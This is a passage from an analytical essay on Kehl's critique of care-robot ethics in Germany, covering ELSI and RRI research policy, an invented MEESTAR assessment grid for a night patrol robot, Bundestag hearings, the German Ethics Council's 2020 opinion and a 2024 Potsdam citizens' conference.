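Kehl's reply to the Sparrows is weaker on this point. He says developers want to relieve carers, not replace them, which is true of the projects he describes. But a care home can use a machine in ways its developers never intended, and Kehl himself takes the danger of staff cuts seriously. In the Bundestag report he cites the Sparrows for the concern that automation could undermine human contact. He shares their worry about the direction of change and mainly objects that they extrapolate it too far.

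The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh is more critical of what he calls "doom scenarios". Kehl quotes his 2016 remark that "ethics is a journey, and new technologies influence the story". If this is right, ethicists cannot simply judge a future care home by today's standards, because people's ideas of good care may change as they live with new devices. This is a fair warning against confident predictions, but it doesn't help us decide which changes to welcome. For example, residents may stop complaining once they get used to seeing nobody all day, but that wouldn't make their home any better.

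### Whether evidence has caught up

Kehl partly excuses the speculation because ethicists had little evidence about real use. He cites Nylander and colleagues, who called on ethicists to study how people actually use robots. A year after Kehl's chapter, Remmers (2019), in *Pflege und Technik*, still found that the effects of care technology needed more research and that the debate could only be tentative. Remmers co-wrote the expert opinion behind Kehl's criteria, so his judgement is not entirely independent.

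Some later findings are more concrete. The transfer robot that Nielsen describes removed the need for a second carer, which is a real effect on daily work. But the figures do not show whether the second carer then spent more time with residents, which is what matters under the criteria. In *Robotik in der Pflege?*, his report on a July 2026 event in Zittau for people interested in care robotics, Fabisch (2026) calls for regular trials with users and for staff training whenever a home introduces new technology. These recommendations suggest that practical experience is still limited, though a report on one event is weak evidence about the whole field.

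None of this weakens Kehl's charge much. Better evidence could even strengthen it, since ethicists who can study real robots have less justification for relying on imagined ones. A trial of a transport robot could not refute a scenario about a home without human staff, but it could test whether robots reduce human contact if researchers measured how many minutes a day each resident spends with a carer before the robot arrives and a year later.

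## How ethics can steer research or merely ease its path

Ethicists' influence on a robot depends partly on when they join the project and who pays them. For a long time they worked alongside technical research instead of inside it. This work, called ELSI research after the ethical, legal and social implications it studies, began in the 1990s with the Human Genome Project. It aims to spot harmful effects early enough to prevent them, for example through regulation.

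Critics complained that ELSI researchers were too far from the laboratory to change anything and too dependent on the programme's money to question it. Kehl quotes a 2011 essay by the bioethicist Christoph Rehmann-Sutter, who warned that such work could become "a kind of social lubricant" for introducing technology with as little friction as possible. Rehmann-Sutter was writing about biomedicine, in a volume that Kehl co-edited.

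Newer policies bring ethical questions into the project itself. The European Union made responsible research and innovation (RRI) a central concept of its Horizon 2020 research programme. Under RRI, researchers should work on large social problems such as ageing and involve the people affected early. They should also build values into the design, treating privacy, for example, as a design requirement like battery life.

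The German research ministry calls its own version "integrated research" and has applied it in care projects since 2012. According to the Bundestag report, teams must give ethical dilemmas, data protection, liability, user acceptance and business models the same weight as the engineering. They must address these issues within the project from the start; a separate study alongside it is not enough.

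Placing ethicists inside robotics projects addresses the complaint about distance but not the one about money. They depend on the funding at least as much as outside observers did, and an ethicist who concludes that nobody should build the robot is arguing for an end to their own job. The ministry's list also puts ethics next to user acceptance and business models, which a team needs anyway to sell the robot.

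Kehl advises modest expectations. Ethicists are used to reflecting from a distance, but now have to discuss technical details with engineers and social scientists who work very differently.

### One robot in the MEESTAR grid

MEESTAR is a workshop method for finding ethical problems in assistive technology. It originated in an initiative of the research ministry, and Arne Manzeschke and colleagues published it in 2013. Ideally, people from several disciplines spend a few days examining one device. They consider seven ethical dimensions at three levels (individual, organisation and society) and rate what they find from completely unproblematic to unacceptable.

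The grid below is an invented example of a robot that patrols the corridors of a care home at night and calls a nurse when it finds a resident out of bed.

| Dimension | Individual | Organisation | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | A nurse reaches a fallen resident sooner | Nurses make fewer rounds | Families come to accept supervision by machine |
| Autonomy | Staff send a resident who enjoys walking at night back to bed | Nurses follow the alarm over their own judgement | Homes without robots become hard to find |
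| Safety | The robot startles someone, who falls | Nobody notices a fall when the robot breaks down | Legislators have to decide who is liable |
| Privacy | A camera films residents in their nightclothes | Managers can see where nurses are | Insurers ask for the recordings |
| Justice | Residents who stay in bed get less attention | Small homes cannot afford the robot | Public money goes to machines instead of staff |
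| Participation | A resident can move around the building more freely | Residents have no say in the purchase | People with dementia have no say in research policy |
| Self-conception | A resident feels watched | Nurses feel they only respond to alarms | People see frailty as a technical problem |

Suppose the group welcomes the faster help after a fall but rates the filming as unacceptable. It might then ask the engineers to replace the camera with a sensor that detects people without identifying them, which would benefit the residents.

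But the grid does not show whether the home should use the robot. Kehl notes that MEESTAR is explicitly not meant to give a general verdict on a device, and that its users have to weigh the conflicting concerns themselves. Some concerns are also beyond the control of the team's engineers, who can change a sensor but can't decide how many nurses work at night or how the state divides its money between machines and staff. A group could call one of these problems unacceptable and advise the team to stop, but some of its members would probably be earning their living from the project.

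### The ambivalence argument

In a MEESTAR workshop, the standard of judgement is set mainly by the people who develop, introduce and use the device, and the ethicist mediates between them. For Kehl, this fits a wider change described by the sociologist Alexander Bogner, who uses "ethicisation" for the growing habit of treating conflicts over technology as ethical questions. Bogner argues that ethicists' expertise loses value in this change, while procedures with many participants become a source of legitimacy.

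Kehl's argument can be set out as follows:

1. Nobody can develop care robots responsibly without ethical reflection, because facts about needs do not show what is desirable.
2. RRI and similar policies turn this reflection into procedures and hand much of it to people who are not ethicists.
3. Professional ethicists become moderators and lose influence over the result.
4. The public debate therefore matters more.
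5. Ethicists serve that debate badly, because their partly speculative scenarios do little to correct a distorted picture of robots and may even reinforce it.
6. Ethics therefore has an ambivalent role. Responsible development depends on it, but professional ethicists are losing influence and do not make up for this in public.

The argument is less paradoxical than Kehl suggests, because the meaning of "ethics" changes. In the first premise it means reflection, which anyone can do, and in the third it means a profession, so people can reflect more on technology while ethicists have less say.

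The ethicists' loss may also not be a harm. Kehl holds that only society can legitimately decide whether a development is desirable. If he is right, ethicists lose only a final word they were never entitled to. They also keep some influence over the procedures. By choosing the seven dimensions, the ethicist Manzeschke and his colleagues largely decided what each workshop would discuss.

The loss becomes a harm if the new procedures lead to worse reflection. This seems likely when everyone taking part wants the project to continue, or when nobody can speak for a resident with advanced dementia. An independent ethicist is in a better position to point out that a popular compromise rests on a bad argument than a moderator who has to keep everyone talking. Kehl has no evidence on how often the procedures worsen reflection, and his main example from care is MEESTAR. His third premise is plausible,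 but he has not shown that the loss has made care robots worse.

### Discussing how, but not whether

Kehl's own complaint is that research programmes discuss how to use technology in care, while society has never properly discussed whether to use it. He warns that without a broad debate, economic interests may commit the country to a technology too early and without anyone openly deciding on it. Parts of his chapter suggest that ethics makes technology push respectable, but that is not his conclusion. The charge that ethics acts as a lubricant is Rehmann-Sutter's and concerns classical ELSI research, and the point about participation as a source of legitimacy is Bogner's.

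The intelligent care trolley shows how these points could combine. The team decided to test it without collecting personal data, which improved the trolley and also removed a reason to oppose it. This is legitimate because ethical reflection is partly meant to answer justified objections. But ethics merely eases the project's path when someone has a more basic objection, such as that the ward needs another nurse, and the project provides no way to act on it.

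Research programmes seem to leave little room for such objections. According to the Bundestag report, the ministry's programme also aims to make Germany a leading supplier of care technology, which raises the fear that officials already see technology as the main solution. Such a programme makes it hard to ask which non-technical changes would serve people better. The report finds a similar gap in public debate, where people cite the staff shortage almost by reflex to present robots as unavoidable. This hides other options, such as changes in migration, labour-market and social policy.

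The report nevertheless sounds more positive about German research policy than the chapter does. It describes needs-driven development as largely established and says that funding programmes already include user participation. TAB's four-page summary, *TAB-Fokus Nr. 17* (2018), calls ethical assessment during development the most sensible way for now to deal with robots' unclear effects.

Most of this tension disappears if we distinguish projects from programmes. A team can consult nurses carefully about a lifter even though nobody has asked them how much public money should go to lifters. The Bundestag report recommends more participation in setting the overall goals of research policy. But some of the tension remains, because a project funded to develop a robot can hardly end with a decision not to build one.

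One could reply that a robotics programme is the wrong place to ask whether care needs robots, because the research ministry funds research, while parliament and the insurers shape staffing and pay. This division of labour is fair only if somebody else asks the question, and Kehl's point is that in 2018 neither politicians nor the public were doing so. The question also needs to be more specific than he makes it. A useful debate would ask, for example, whether machines should wash people, or whether a home should buy a patrol robot or pay for another night nurse.

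### A legal change that may favour devices

Without this debate, politicians made decisions that could make the use of robots more likely. Kehl's example is the 2017 reform of care insurance, under which someone who manages with an aid counts as independent. The reform was meant to treat people with cognitive and mental impairments more fairly, but the Bundestag report warns that it could help to give technical solutions priority over human ones. TAB's summary suggests a right of veto for people entitled to benefits, so that the rules do not systematically favour machines.

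No one has yet shown this effect for robots, so it is better described as a risk. In 2024, participants in a citizens' conference in Potsdam were still calling for health and care insurance to cover supportive robots. As long as insurers rarely pay for them, assessors will meet few people who can live independently because of a robot. The reform would matter more once robots became cheap or insurers began to cover them, so a right of veto would be most useful if parliament introduced it before then.

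### Could pilot projects push the technology too?

Kehl wants funders to support "lighthouse" projects, in which care homes or companies try out promising robots early, even if they still lack some functions. He describes these projects as protected spaces for experiment and learning, where the public could see real robots and ethicists could study their effects.

TAB's summary also describes lighthouses as places for learning, but introduces them as a way to bring promising robots into practical use. This sounds much more like technology push. A home that has trained its staff and rearranged its supply routes for a robot has a reason to keep it, even if residents do not benefit much.

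Kehl makes a good point that nobody can learn how a robotic trolley changes a ward just by discussing it. But a pilot project is a protected space for learning only if it is allowed to fail. Funders would have to decide beforehand which results would end it, and ideally compare the robot with spending the same money on staff.

A project that the welfare organisation Caritas planned in Garmisch-Partenkirchen shows how easily learning and pushing can mix. According to the published abstracts of a 2019 expert session at the Bundestag, Caritas wanted to work with the German Aerospace Center to test a wheelchair with a robot arm and a humanoid robot called Justin in a care home. Both had been developed for space travel. The trials were to run for one week per quarter over five years. Caritas promised to focus on the wishes of staff, residents and relatives, and a survey of seven carers and five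 patients had found strong support.

Even so, taking two space robots into a care home to find out what they can do there is close to a typical case of technology push. A week at a time is also too short for staff to settle into new routines. Alexander Huhn, who presented the project for Caritas, complained in the same abstract that public funding was very "technology-driven" and that research on benefits and ethics was missing.

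### What followed Kehl's report

Members of parliament discussed Kehl's report with experts at that session on 20 February 2019. The programme included the question of what role automation should play in care, which is close to the question of whether to use robots. Three speakers shared fifteen minutes to comment on this, and a half-hour discussion followed.

Peter Tackenberg of the nurses' association DBfK considered automation secondary and wanted better staffing, better pay and a lighter workload first. He also called for a moratorium on robots in personal care. The nursing researcher Manfred Hülsken-Giesler argued that society had not yet decided what good care should be. He advised continuing to consider alternatives until someone had shown that technology frees up time.

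Christine Weiß, who spoke from the perspective of research funding, reported that the research ministry had already issued a call for "robotic systems for care" with a planned budget of about €20 million. Applications had closed two days before the session. By her estimate, €8 million to €10 million of the €89 million for digital technology in nursing was already going to research projects on care robots. The new call included a companion project to assess the robots from the standpoint of nursing research, and Weiß said that care practitioners help to review proposals. This gives practitioners some influence beyond individual projects, but in a robotics call they can only choose among proposals for robots.

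A year later, the German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat) published the opinion *Robotik für gute Pflege* (2020). The council wanted to promote robots that benefit both carers and the people they care for, so it largely took their use for granted. It even advised care homes to consider possible robots when planning their buildings. But it also said that robots should enter regular care only with sufficient evidence that they improve its quality, and that paying for them must not lead to cuts elsewhere. It wanted care guidelines to name areas that should stay free of robots because machines would get in the way of human contact. This does raise the question of whether to use robots, though only for particular tasks and not for care as a whole.

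The opinion is also a counterexample to part of Kehl's argument. The professional ethicists on the Deutscher Ethikrat did more than moderate. They helped to write recommendations on safety, funding and training, and the council rejected full care by robots as unrealistic and undesirable. Ethicists can evidently contribute to the debate without relying on speculative scenarios, though this does not show whether the opinion changed what the public thinks.

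The most ambitious attempt to involve the public was the Potsdam citizens' conference, part of the E-cARE project, which the health ministry funded from 2022 to 2025. The organisers, led by medical ethicists, wrote to 3,500 randomly chosen residents. Only 62 replied, and the organisers drew 25 of them by lot, taking account of age, gender and experience of care. The 21 who stayed to the end met on three weekends in 2024, questioned eleven experts and wrote the declaration themselves. The conference matches the division of labour that Bogner describes, in which ethicists organise the procedure and citizens make the judgements.

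The result suggests that this can work fairly well. In the Universität Potsdam's *Erklärung Potsdamer Bürgerinnen und Bürger zur Robotik in der Altenpflege* (2024), the citizens made concrete demands for independent long-term studies that also look for negative effects, and for robots to be used only where both carers and the people in their care demonstrably benefit. However, so few people replied that the participants were probably unusually interested in the subject, so they don't represent the whole public.

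The guiding question was what matters to us when robots are used in care for older people, which assumes that they will be used. The citizens considered alternatives, such as shared housing, and insisted that politicians should not neglect other forms of care. But they also called it necessary to push ahead with introducing social robots. The organisers planned to use the declaration in an ethics guideline for the health ministry, which would again be mainly about how to use such technology appropriately.

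The Universität Potsdam declaration leaves the decision to use a robot mostly to the individual. People should be able to record their wishes in advance, and nobody should have to accept a robot or receive worse care for refusing one. The citizens disagreed on whether a home should need active consent or could assume consent unless someone objects.

An individual right to refuse is valuable, but it can't replace the public decision that Kehl wants. A resident who turns down a robot needs a human carer instead. If the home has only one nurse on duty at night, the resident's choice depends on staffing and budget decisions that others have already made.
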